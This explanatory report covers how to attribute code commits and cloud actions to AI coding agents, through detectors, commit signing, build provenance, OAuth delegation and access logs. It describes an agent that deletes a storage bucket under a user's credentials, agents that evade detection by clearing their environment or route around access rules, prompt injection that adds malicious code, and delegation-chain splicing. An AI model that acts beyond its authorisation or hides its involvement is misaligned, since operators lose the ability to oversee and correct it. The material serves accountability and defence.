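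At the real share of agent commits, the model's recall would be 0.792 and its precision 0.143. In the example of 10,000 commits, it would find 467 of the 590 agent commits but wrongly flag about 2,800 others. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the researchers gave it a fixed threshold but tuned the thresholds of the trained detectors. A stricter threshold would probably have produced fewer false alarms but missed more agent commits.

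### How reliable are the "human" labels?

All of these scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels are often wrong. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 "human" pull requests in AIDev for explicit signs of AI use, such as a trailer naming a tool, and found them in 334 (5.0%). This is a minimum, because the search could not find agent work without such signs. The AgenTag detector, which had no access to the signs, gave 87 of the "human" requests a probability above 0.9 of being agent work. About 39% of those 87 had explicit signs, so the detector was finding some real AI use that the labels had missed.

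Most of the commits that agents make in a project can go unlabelled. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that translated a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Language models wrote all the code and made all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) had an agent's account name or trailer. The other 1,990 looked like human work, so any study that relied on labels would have misclassified them. Early in the project, the agents had used the Git credentials already on the developers' machines and added no trailers. One project can't show how common this is.

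Labels are also scarce in projects that ask for them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects whose pull request forms ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 included such a disclosure.

The agents a search finds also depend on the kind of label it looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits in public repositories, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. The AIDev dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, which they attribute to squashing having erased the agent's name. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their agent group because their rules could not identify its commits, so any unlabelled Codex commits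 in their data would count as human.

Some of the 590 false alarms in the example could therefore be real agent commits. Suppose a tenth of the 9,410 "human" commits were agent work. If the detector flagged these as often as it flags labelled agent commits, 468 of the false alarms would be correct, and its true precision would be 86%. If they looked no different from human commits to the detector, only about 59 would be correct, and the precision would be 40%. The data can't show which is closer to the truth, and Horikawa and colleagues say the direction of the bias is unknown. They also note that finding commits after removing their labels is a different task from finding undisclosed agent work. People who hide their use of an agent may also edit its commit messages.

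The agent label is also imprecise, because the detectors are trained to treat every commit that carries it as written entirely by an agent, even when a person wrote most of it.

### Choosing what to review

Detection is still useful for deciding which commits to check first. When Horikawa and colleagues selected the 1% of commits that their main detector scored highest, 31.6% were agent commits. A team with time to check 100 of its 10,000 commits would find about 32 by agents this way, compared with about 6 if it chose at random. It would still miss about 95% of the agent commits, so a low score would not justify skipping a commit that looked suspicious on other grounds.

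A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but it could harm a contributor much more if a project used the result to punish people. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a study of detectors that examine code, found that the false-alarm rate in the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate. Using one threshold for all languages would therefore be unfair to people who write in less common ones. The study also found many more false alarms when a detector highlighted particular lines than when it judged a whole file. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors perform especially poorly on code that people and models wrote together, which is common in real projects.

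Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent label. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but neither their agreement nor a detector's score could establish who was right.

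Even if a detector correctly attributed Alice's billing fix to a particular product, the company still wouldn't know which session or configuration produced it, or who requested it. A person could also imitate an agent's style to shift the blame. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their involvement at commit time, in a form that survives later edits and squashing, such as signed data attached to the commit.

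## What do signatures and build provenance prove?

The signed data that Horikawa and colleagues recommend would build on tools developers already use to sign commits and finished programs. These tools could protect the record of Alice's billing fix, but they could not help with the deleted bucket, because the agent removed it by calling the cloud company's API directly, without a commit or a build.

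### Signing with a long-lived key

Git leaves commits unsigned unless someone sets up signing. GSI's *Git — Signing Commits & Tags* (2026), a guide from a German physics laboratory, explains how to sign with an SSH key, which many developers already have for logging in to servers. For Alice, the process would work like this:

1. Alice creates a key pair and keeps the private key on her laptop.
2. She adds the public key to her GitHub account. Colleagues can also put it in a list of allowed signers on their own machines.
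3. When she commits, Git assembles a short text containing the tree hash, the hash of the previous commit, the author and committer lines, and the message.
4. A signing program signs this text with her private key, and Git stores the signature in the commit.
5. GitHub, or a colleague's copy of Git, checks the signature against her public key. If it matches, GitHub shows a "Verified" badge beside the commit.

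The signature covers the whole message, including the trailers, which Morrison's proposed signature would leave out. If Ben deleted the Assisted-by line, Alice's signature would no longer match, but he could leave the new commit unsigned or sign it himself.

A signature doesn't prove that the author line is true either. Alice could sign a commit that lists Ben as its author. If Ben had turned on vigilant mode, an optional setting described in GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub would mark the commit only "Partially verified".

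Anyone who copies Alice's private key can sign as her. Revoking the key does not remove the "Verified" badge from earlier commits, because GitHub permanently keeps the result of its first successful check. This helps when an employee leaves and their key expires, but a commit that a thief signed and uploaded before Alice noticed the theft would also stay "Verified". GitHub stores the time of each check, so an investigator who knows roughly when the theft happened can list the commits that passed the check after that time.

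### Signing with a certificate that lasts minutes

Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids the need to guard a key for years. People often call its method "keyless", although Chainguard, a software security company, points out that it does use keys and simply throws them away. The version for commits is a program called Gitsign, and Sigstore's *Gitsign* documentation shows how a developer would use it:

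1. Alice commits as usual. Gitsign creates a temporary key pair and opens her browser.
2. She logs in with an account she already has, such as Google or GitHub, and Gitsign receives a token confirming her email address.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate issuer, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that address for a few minutes.
4. Gitsign signs the commit and records the signing in Rekor, a public transparency log.

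A colleague who later runs Git's verification command would see something like this:

```
gitsign: Good signature from [alice@example.com]
Validated Git signature: true
Validated Rekor entry: true
```

The last line is necessary because the certificate expired long ago. The log entry shows that the certificate was still valid when Alice signed. An older version of Sigstore's instructions gave this extra step as one reason GitHub did not show its badge for Gitsign signatures. The other was that GitHub did not recognise Sigstore as a certificate issuer.

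Programs can sign in the same way. Buildkite, a company that runs automated builds, explains that a Fulcio certificate can contain the address of a build service instead of an email address. An agent that runs in an automated job can therefore sign under the job's identity, without a person's key.

### Whose key does an agent use?

Git has a setting that signs every commit made on a machine. If Alice has turned it on and her key is available without a password, an agent that commits in her terminal will sign with her key. Gitsign's browser login would normally interrupt the agent, but Gitsign can cache a login for the short time it remains valid.

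In this arrangement, signing can make attribution worse. An unsigned commit with Alice's name is weak evidence against her because anyone could have typed the name. A signed commit looks like proof that she made the change, but it shows only that someone or something used her key. The company could give the agent a separate key, or Alice could keep hers on a hardware device that requires a touch for each signature, which would at least stop the agent from signing while she is in a meeting.

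Vendors differ on whether their agents sign commits by default. Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's agent in GitHub's automated jobs, stopped signing commits by default in July 2025, according to the release notes in DevOps Actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025). The change let the agent use ordinary Git commands, which work better with the checks that many teams run before each commit. Anthropic's instructions describe two ways to turn signing back on. One creates commits through GitHub, which signs them automatically, but this method doesn't support operations such as rebasing. The other uses an SSH key that the operator supplies.

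| Arrangement | Whose key signs | Whom the signature identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on Alice's laptop, long-lived key | Alice's | Alice |
| Agent on Alice's laptop, Gitsign | A temporary key | Alice, by email address |
| Agent in an automated job, Gitsign | A temporary key | The job |
| Claude Code Action, signing through GitHub | GitHub's | The GitHub app that made the commit |
| Claude Code Action, SSH key | The operator's | The account that lists the key |
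| Copilot cloud agent | One under GitHub's control | Copilot |
| Person merging on GitHub's website | GitHub's | GitHub |

### How GitHub's Copilot agent signs its work

Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers instead of the requester's computer, did not sign its commits in 2025. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a blog post from June of that year, shows how this made forgery harder to detect. The blogger copied Copilot's name and email address from a real commit, put them on their own commit and uploaded it. Neither the forgery nor Copilot's real commits had a "Verified" badge, so nobody could use the badge to tell them apart.

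The blogger's company required signed commits and had to turn the rule off to accept Copilot's work. The blogger concludes that this was a reasonable tradeoff because the company had other safeguards, including code review. That may be true for security, but the company could no longer use the author line to tell Copilot's commits from imitations.

GitHub has since made two changes. In March 2026, it added a link to the session's log, as announced in GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. In April, it began signing every commit, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, so the agent can now work in projects that require signatures. If Alice had given the billing task to Copilot, the commit might look like this:

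```
Author: copilot-swe-agent[bot]

billing: round tax once per invoice

Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log>
Co-authored-by: Alice Moreno <alice@example.com>
```

In the earlier example, Alice was the author and the agent was the co-author. Here the roles are reversed, so a search for agents' names in co-author lines would miss Copilot's commits.

An investigator can check the badge, then read the author line to identify the agent and the co-author line to identify the requester. The link leads to the particular session, unlike the label on Alice's original commit. The session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. The log is therefore much better evidence than a typed label, although it is not a full record of the configuration.

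All of this evidence depends on GitHub, which runs the agent, controls the signing, stores the log and displays the badge. The signature protects the log's address but not its contents, and the commit doesn't include a hash of the log, so a reader cannot use the commit to check whether the log has changed. People who can open the project on GitHub can open the log, but the link might not work for a customer who received a copy of the code.

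Users can archive a cloud session but not delete it. They can delete sessions that ran on their own computers, and GitHub keeps those sessions private by default. An investigator is therefore more likely to find the log if Alice used the cloud agent than if she ran Copilot on her laptop.

The signature also doesn't show whether Alice wanted the change. Suppose Copilot read a web page with hidden instructions and added a line that sent invoices to a stranger. GitHub would sign that commit in the same way, with Alice as co-author. The badge would correctly show that Copilot made the commit, but not whether the code was safe or did what Alice asked.

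### Merging can replace the signature

Even a properly signed commit may not reach the shared version intact. Ben could merge Copilot's pull request in several ways:

- **An ordinary merge** keeps the original commits and their signatures, and adds a new commit that joins them to the shared version.
- **A squash on GitHub's website** produces a commit that GitHub signs with its own key. The badge now shows that GitHub created the combined commit, whoever wrote the code.
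- **A rebase on GitHub's website** leaves the new commits unsigned. GitHub explains that it cannot sign these for the original committer because it doesn't have their private key.
- **A rebase on Ben's laptop** lets Ben sign the new commits. His key would then vouch for commits that Copilot wrote.

An investigator may therefore have to look in the pull request for Copilot's signature. Requiring signed commits cannot prevent this loss, because a squash commit signed by GitHub meets the requirement.

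People also rewrite commits for reasons unrelated to attribution. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a discussion on the Python project's forum, a contributor had rewritten a set of Copilot commits because the bot that checks contributors' legal agreements could not handle them. Another participant had to check an earlier branch to see Copilot listed as the author.

### From the commit to the finished program

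The company may want to check that the program running on its servers was built from the reviewed code. A commit signature can't establish this, because the build produces new files that the signature doesn't cover.

in-toto, an open framework for describing how people and machines make software, has a standard format for this kind of evidence. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject (the files it is about, identified by their hashes) and a predicate (the claims about those files), along with a field giving the type of claim. A signature then covers the whole statement, which no longer applies if someone changes the billing program.

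SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of security guidelines that uses in-toto's format. SLSA has separate tracks for builds and source code:

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record describes the build | The team keeps its code in a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | The code host preserves the history and records how each change came about |
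| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from its signing secrets | The code host also enforces the organisation's rules continuously |
| 4 | None | Two trusted people must agree to every change on protected branches |

An agent that impersonates a person can weaken code review as well as the record of who made a change. At its highest level, SLSA's *Source* specification requires two trusted people, defined as humans, who can be either the uploader and a different reviewer or two reviewers. If the agent on Alice's laptop commits and uploads code under her name, she appears to be the uploader, so Ben's review alone meets the rule, even if Alice never read the code. If the agent used its own account, two people would have to review the change.

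An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided no single person can change the robot's identity or code. The specification gives Dependabot, a program that updates software components, as an example. An AI agent fits this category less well, because one person's prompt can change what it does without changing its code.

### Where could the record name an agent?

The invented record below describes a build of the billing program. Angle brackets replace web addresses, and the hashes are shortened.

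```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "billing-program",
    "digest": {"sha256": "5f2c..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<automated GitHub build>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "<billing project>",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
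        "github_actor": "ben-osei"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "<billing project>",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "9a1e..."}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "<GitHub-hosted builder>"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-4812",
        "examplecorp_agent": {
          "agent": "CodeHelper",
          "model": "model-4.2",
          "session": "billing-7c3a",
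          "requester": "alice@example.com"
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

| Information | Field | Standard or local? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished program | `subject` | Standard |
| The commit behind it | `resolvedDependencies` | Standard |
| The platform that ran the build | `builder` | Standard |
| This particular build | `invocationId` | Standard |
| The account that started the build | `github_actor` | A platform's own entry inside a standard field |
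| The agent, model, session and requester | `examplecorp_agent` | Local addition |

The standard fields identify the commit and the build, but none records the agent that wrote the code. The `github_actor` entry in an older format, described in SLSA's *PROVENANCE FORMAT*, doesn't identify the agent either. Here it contains Ben's account because his merge started the build, although Alice requested the change.

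SLSA allows organisations to add their own entries to build records if the entry names begin with the organisation's name and an underscore. Programs generally ignore entries they don't recognise, but verifiers should reject unexpected ones in `externalParameters` because outsiders can influence those values. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* copies Assisted-by lines into `externalParameters` and says that programs which don't recognise the new entry will ignore it, but a strict verifier could refuse the billing program because of its AI label. Putting the entry under `metadata`, where Docker puts its own additional build information, avoids this problem.

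Signing a record also doesn't make an agent's name copied from the commit message more reliable, because someone could have typed the wrong name before the build began. The record would be better evidence if the build platform got the agent's identity from a source that the developer couldn't edit.

The company would also need its own check for the new entry. According to the blog Engineer in Tokyo, GitHub's standard verification command compares the expected owner or project with the signing certificate and doesn't need to read the claims in the record. So it would accept the billing program whether `examplecorp_agent` was correct, wrong or missing.

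The source track would be a more natural place to identify an agent, since it describes how each commit came about. But SLSA lets each code host choose the format of that description. SLSA's *source tool*, which shows how a GitHub project could follow the track, is still a proof of concept.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source programming tools. All had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers did it:

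1. They submitted a pull request, and one of the project's automated workflows ran its code with the project's own permissions.
2. The code put malicious files in a cache, a store of files that builds reuse.
3. The release workflow later loaded those files.
4. The malicious code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory, and used it to obtain a Sigstore certificate and publish the packages.

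The provenance correctly identified the project, workflow and type of build machine, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. A better clue was that new packages had appeared during the two workflow runs, even though both runs failed. According to SLSA, standard verification tools do not check for this.

Some reports said the packages had met build level 3, but the provenance built into npm, the service that distributed them, meets only level 2. A level 3 platform would have stopped one build from poisoning another's cache and kept the signing credentials out of reach. It still would not have checked whether the source code was malicious.

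Short-lived certificates reduce the risk of key theft but don't remove it, because a thief needs the token for only a few minutes. An AI agent that runs commands inside a build could misuse a token in the same way. The signature would identify the workflow, so an investigator would need other records to discover that an agent was responsible.

### Red Hat's two checks on an agent

Provenance can also describe the agent itself. Agents that work together often provide an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) proposes checking both where the card came from and which program is serving it.

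The first check uses Sigstore. The automated build that produces the card signs it and records the project and commit it came from. Before accepting the card, Red Hat's management software checks the signature, confirms that the expected workflow made the card, and looks for the entry in Rekor. The second check happens while the agent is running. The management software uses SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs their own identities, to confirm that the card belongs to the program presenting it.

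Both checks are needed because an impostor could pass the first with a copy of a genuine card, and a genuine agent could pass the second while presenting a card that an attacker had altered in storage to redirect requests.

The scheme accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature, even when a company has configured it to block cards with invalid ones. Red Hat allows this so that teams can adopt signing gradually. However, an attacker who can replace a stored card could also remove its signature, and the unsigned replacement would pass the build check. A company would need to reject unsigned cards once all its teams had started signing.

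Red Hat acknowledges that neither check proves an agent has the skills its card lists. The work is experimental and not part of a supported product. A card also doesn't identify the session that made a particular change. If CodeHelper had such a card, an investigator could find the commit that produced it, but would still need the session's record to learn what instructions the agent received on Tuesday afternoon.

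### Signing a record of the session

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a record that would connect a commit to the sessions behind it. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing programs and build records. Their design uses an in-toto statement with the commit as its subject. The statement must identify an accountable owner and the harness, including its version. It can also list the model the harness requested, the model that answered, the tools and the human reviewers.

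The statement can include the address and hash of each session log. The hash would reveal any later change to a log, a protection that Copilot's link lacks. It would not recover a deleted log, and Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signed statement could still be incomplete or untrue. They describe the parts of the system but do not report using it.

OpenFab, a similar proposal described by the TODO Group (2026), adds human approval. It turns a request into a specification with conditions a program can test, produces the code, and signs a record only if the tests pass. A project can require several people to approve the result, so nobody can merge their own work alone. This would give Alice's company some evidence that people approved the billing fix, but not that they read it carefully.

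Someone must also check whether the person who gave such an approval was entitled to give it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed provenance as proof of human authority, of the software's safety or of its compliance with requirements. If OpenFab's record contained Ben's approval, the company would still have to check whether he was allowed to approve billing changes.

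## How can an access log name both the agent and the person behind it?

The deleted bucket left only an entry in the cloud company's access log, so that entry has to contain something that leads to the agent. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```
time:          Tuesday 14:32
operation:     delete bucket
bucket:        invoices
user:          alice
```

This is impersonation. Under delegation, with both names in the credential, the entry might have looked like this:

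```
time:          Tuesday 14:32
operation:     delete bucket
bucket:        invoices
on behalf of:  alice
agent:         codehelper
session:       tidying-2e9f
```

The colleague could now tell this deletion from the one Alice made by hand that morning, and use the session identifier to find the right transcript. Delegation also makes an agent easier to control. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, points out that an agent with a person's token has all of that person's permissions, and that nobody can cut off the agent without cutting off the person too. If CodeHelper had its own identity, the company could give it fewer permissions than Alice and revoke them while she kept working.

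### Exchanging Alice's token for one with two names

OAuth is the set of standards that lets people give an app access to their calendar, for example, without handing over a password. An extension called token exchange, or RFC 8693, can put two names in one token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how it works. For the deleted bucket, the steps would be:

1. Alice logs in, and her company's authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
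2. CodeHelper sends the server this token (the subject token), a second token that identifies CodeHelper (the actor token), and the address of the storage service it wants to use.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether CodeHelper may act for Alice.
4. The server issues a new, short-lived token with both names.
5. CodeHelper presents the new token to the storage service, which copies both names into its log.

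The new token might contain the following, with angle brackets replacing addresses and times:

```
{
  "iss": "<the company's authorisation server>",
  "aud": "<the storage service>",
  "exp": "<Tuesday 14:40>",
  "scope": "list-buckets delete-buckets",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "codehelper"
  }
}
```

The first four fields give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, the expiry time and the permissions. The outer "sub" (subject) identifies the person, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent.

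With both names, the storage service can check whether CodeHelper may delete buckets and whether Alice may delete this one. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Reece (2026) argues that services need both checks. If a service checked only the agent's permission, someone could trick an agent that is allowed to delete buckets into deleting another person's bucket.

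A company can use token exchange and still log only Alice's name. If CodeHelper sends her token without an actor token, the new token contains no actor, and the result is impersonation. The authorisation server may also decline to issue a token with both names, and the storage service may not log the agent's name. A customer therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim to support token exchange whether its logs will name both Alice and CodeHelper.

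The "act" field also doesn't show whether the actor is an AI agent. In Jones and colleagues' example, the actor is an administrator. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors or to represent them across different kinds of token. A company could add a session identifier inside "act", but services outside the company might not be able to interpret it.

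Cancelling Alice's original token might not stop the agent either. The standard treats the exchange as a one-time event, so the new token can remain valid until it expires. One of the standard's example tokens lasts a minute and another lasts an hour, which is long enough for an agent to delete many buckets.

### What can a service conclude about earlier agents?

Suppose CodeHelper had passed the job to a sub-agent called BucketScout. After another exchange, the token would have one "act" field inside another:

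```
"sub": "alice@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "bucketscout",
  "act": {
    "sub": "codehelper"
  }
}
```

The outer actor, BucketScout, is making the request, and CodeHelper acted earlier. Longer chains have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

The storage service may use only the top-level fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The service could log that the job came through CodeHelper, but it could not refuse the request for that reason. The company would have to enforce such a rule at the authorisation server, before the server issued the token.

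The server's signature shows that the server put these names in the token, but not that the agents passed the job along in that order. Darinor describes an attack called delegation chain splicing, disclosed on the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. Suppose an attacker controlled BucketScout, which still held a token for Ben from an earlier job. BucketScout could send Ben's token with an actor token from Alice's job. If the server checked only that each token was valid, it would issue a properly signed token that listed BucketScout as acting for Ben, and the log would name the wrong person.

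The standard has an optional field, "may_act", that lists who may act for the person named in a token. A server using it would reject an agent that Ben had never authorised. But Ben had authorised BucketScout for the earlier job, so the field might not help here. The server would also have to check that both tokens belonged to the same job.

### How an agent proves its own identity

Token exchange requires CodeHelper to have its own credential, which a workload identity provides. This identity belongs to a running program, and the system that issues it first checks what the program is and where it is running.

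*Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026) explains how agents could use SPIFFE, the standard behind Red Hat's second check on agent cards. SPIFFE gives each program an identifier that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/codehelper`, and a credential that expires quickly and renews automatically. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group builds on SPIFFE, and every SPIFFE identifier is also a valid WIMSE identifier.

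An agent's credential needs protection from theft. Flanagan, in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), compares a bearer token to cash, which a thief can spend. A token bound to a key works only for a program that can also prove it has the key. WIMSE does this with two tokens:

- **The identity token** contains the program's identifier and its public key.
- **The proof token** is a short message that the program signs with its private key for a particular request. It includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a hash of the identity token. It can also include the hash of an OAuth token, which ties the proof to Alice's delegation.

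A thief who found the identity token in a log file could not use it without the private key. OAuth has a similar method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). According to Flanagan, the OAuth group discussed an alternative in September 2026, based on signing parts of each web request.

Binding a token to a key prevents copying, but both of Alice's sessions could still use the same key on her laptop to sign. Each session would need its own key or identifier.

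Kasselman and Lombardo advise against using static API keys (fixed secrets that a program sends to a service) to identify agents, because nothing ties a key to a particular program and companies struggle to replace keys or limit their use.

### Following a request through the company

In this version of the example, BucketScout calls an internal clean-up service, which checks the company's records and then asks the cloud provider to delete the bucket. If everything worked, the company could follow Alice's request through these systems.

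| Step | Credential | Names available to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts CodeHelper | Alice's login | Alice |
| CodeHelper passes the job to BucketScout | A token with CodeHelper as actor | Alice, CodeHelper |
| BucketScout calls the clean-up service | A token with BucketScout as actor and CodeHelper as earlier actor | Alice, BucketScout, CodeHelper |
| The clean-up service checks other internal systems | A transaction token | Alice, plus an identifier for the whole transaction |
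| The clean-up service calls the cloud company | Whatever the cloud company accepts | Possibly only the company's account |

A transaction token is a short-lived token that internal services pass along with a request. The first service to receive the request exchanges the original token for a transaction token. Every internal log can then record the same transaction identifier, so the colleague could find all the related entries with one search. The token works inside one trust domain, a group of systems that accept credentials from the same issuer. According to the IETF's notes from WIMSE's July 2026 meeting, one speaker cited this limit as a reason transaction tokens could not solve a problem involving several domains. Another participant replied that proposals to extend the tokens already exist.

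The chain can break as soon as CodeHelper passes the job to BucketScout. Karthik Rampalli told the same meeting that sub-agents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to the service to come from the first agent. The colleague would then blame CodeHelper for BucketScout's mistake. Rampalli's draft, PEDIGREE, proposes a separate record of each handover. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if they had to prove possession of its key, and another suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent the sharing.

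Some services accept only an API key or a cookie, the string a browser sends to show that a user has logged in. Neither has a standard place for an agent's name. Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a delegation product called Cred, describes an agent that shops for a customer on several retail sites, some of which accept only a session cookie. On those sites, the agent appears to be the logged-in customer. Sweeney asked the people planning the IETF's work on agent auditing to include receipts tied to each action, which would work even when the shop doesn't support OAuth. Such a receipt could help the customer prove that an agent placed an order, although the shop's log would still lack the agent's name.

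### Why company boundaries are difficult

A cloud company that supports OAuth still has to decide whether to trust a token from Alice's employer. Reece divides this into two problems. First, the cloud company needs the public keys that verify the employer's tokens, which an online directory could provide. Second, it needs to know that those keys belong to the employer. Someone has to establish that link at least once, and no directory can remove the need to trust that first step.

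The cloud company could check every request with the employer's server, but this would slow down each call and make it fail whenever the server was offline. The employer would also learn when and where its agents worked, which could be a privacy problem. If the cloud company relied on stored information instead, it might accept a permission that the employer had just cancelled.

Even with token exchange, the cloud company cannot confirm from the finished token alone that each agent passed on no more permission than it had, or that they all acted for the same person. No single company logs the whole chain, so investigators have to combine several companies' records after an incident. Reece lists what a solution would need but does not propose one.

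Reece's requirements also assume that the agent can get access only through the delegated credential. Even with perfect delegation, Alice's agent could have used the key it found on her laptop, and the log would have shown only her name. The company would have to remove such keys before it could treat an entry without an agent's name as evidence that a person acted.

### Aidan Steele's laptop demonstration

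In December 2026, the engineer Aidan Steele showed how CloudTrail, AWS's access log, could record whether an action came from a person or from an agent on that person's laptop. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) divides the task into detecting the agent, proving the result to a remote server and getting it into CloudTrail.

Detecting agents is fairly easy because most don't try to avoid it. When an agent starts another program, it passes along environment variables, which are named settings the new program can read. Claude Code sets one called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID` and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. The new program can use these variables to identify the product and session that probably started it.

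Without a safeguard, an agent could replace the detection program with one that always reports a human user. Proving that the result is genuine became easier in 2026, when Apple released macOS 27, which includes App Attest. App Attest is a form of remote attestation: it lets a program send a server cryptographic proof that a message came from an unaltered copy of that program.

AWS solved the last part in November 2026 by expanding trusted identity propagation, its system for carrying a user's identity from one service to another. A company's identity provider can now add custom information, such as an agent's name, and have it appear in the log. In May, trackr.live's *GitHub OIDC to AWS* had reported that CloudTrail recorded only the subject, intended audience and provider from an outside identity token, and discarded any custom information.

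Together, the parts work like this:

1. Someone, or an agent, runs an AWS command, and AWS's command-line tool asks Steele's program for credentials.
2. The program checks its environment for signs of an agent.
3. It sends the result to an identity provider that Steele built, which verifies that the genuine program sent it.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token with the person's name, the agent, the session and the laptop's serial number.
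5. AWS accepts the token, issues temporary credentials and includes the extra information in CloudTrail.

Steele's program keeps its private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, where other programs cannot use it. It also encrypts the credentials it stores on disk, so an agent cannot read them from a file as Alice's agent did. The encryption ties each stored credential to the result of the agent check.

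Steele published a sample log entry with these fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `subject`, under `onBehalfOf` | aidan | The person |
| `agent` | amp | The agent product |
| `agent_session` | An identifier beginning "T-01a2" | The session |
| `device_serial` | A serial number | The laptop |
| `agent_evidence` | env | Steele's program detected the agent from environment variables |

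The last four fields are in a section called `transactionContext`. They would have given Alice's colleague most of what the original entry lacked. The session identifier would distinguish the tidying run from the billing run and lead to the tidying run's transcript. The entry would still not contain the model version or the agent's instructions. Steele's sample also comes from a harmless AWS request to check whose credentials are in use, so a company would need to test whether the same fields appear for the operations it cares about.

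Steele describes the detection as best-effort. A malicious agent could start a command with an empty environment and disguise which program had launched it. App Attest would then prove that the genuine program had reported a human user, though the report was wrong. A person could also pass as an agent by setting one of the environment variables before deleting a bucket by hand.

These weaknesses matter more for one use Steele suggests, an access rule that lets a person open certain files but refuses the same request from an agent. The rule would stop an agent that keeps its usual variables, but a refused agent might try other ways to finish its task, including one that happens to remove those variables. Steele says the design is mainly for improving operations, not for locking down laptops. The demonstration code is entirely AI-generated, and Steele has not reviewed it closely.

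Steele also suggests adding Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, for sensitive roles. If the program had required a fingerprint before issuing credentials that could delete storage, Alice's agent could not have obtained them while she was in a meeting.

### What the cloud companies record by default

AWS records the user or role whose credentials made a request. A role is a set of permissions that several people or programs can use temporarily, so its name alone may not identify who made the request. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes an optional "source identity" that adds the original user to the log. A company that uses it has to configure it, test it and, where necessary, teach staff to supply it.

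AWS also offers sessions that carry a person's identity. According to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, CloudTrail records the person's user ID in a field called OnBehalfOf. Despite its name, this field doesn't indicate that an agent took part. AWS says a command-line tool can get such a session after the user logs in through a browser. If an agent used the same session in Alice's terminal, the field would contain her ID, just as if she had typed the command. The company would need extra information like Steele's to distinguish the two.

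An agent hosted by AWS can cause the opposite problem. AWS's AgentCore service connects agents to tools through a gateway. Teleport, which sells access-control software, reports that this gateway does not pass on the caller's identity by default, so the CloudTrail log shows the role of the program that ran the tool but not the person who triggered it.

Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID, its service for managing accounts, describes a property called `agentType` that shows whether an identity belongs to an agent. Another, `blueprintId`, identifies the template the agent came from, so an investigator could find other agents with the same template. The log can also record an agent's own user account, which lets the agent work in systems that expect a person.

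A company gets these details only for agents it has registered. For all other people and software, the value is `notAgentic`, which describes the account, not whoever was using it. If an agent used Alice's ordinary account, the log would label its activity `notAgentic`, which is more misleading than no field at all.

Microsoft describes a registered agent identity as a running instance, but administrators create and delete these identities like accounts, so one identity can cover many sessions. The audit log also mainly records changes to accounts and applications, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for a record of a deleted storage container.

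Companies may need to change their monitoring before they benefit from the new fields. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts and reports do not recognise the new agent types. Programs that fetch the logs through Microsoft's API must also explicitly request two of the values.

A user has to grant a registered agent access before it can act for them, as the security company Red Canary shows with a test agent. That consent helps an investigator establish that the user authorized the agent, but it does not show what the user asked the agent to do at a particular time.

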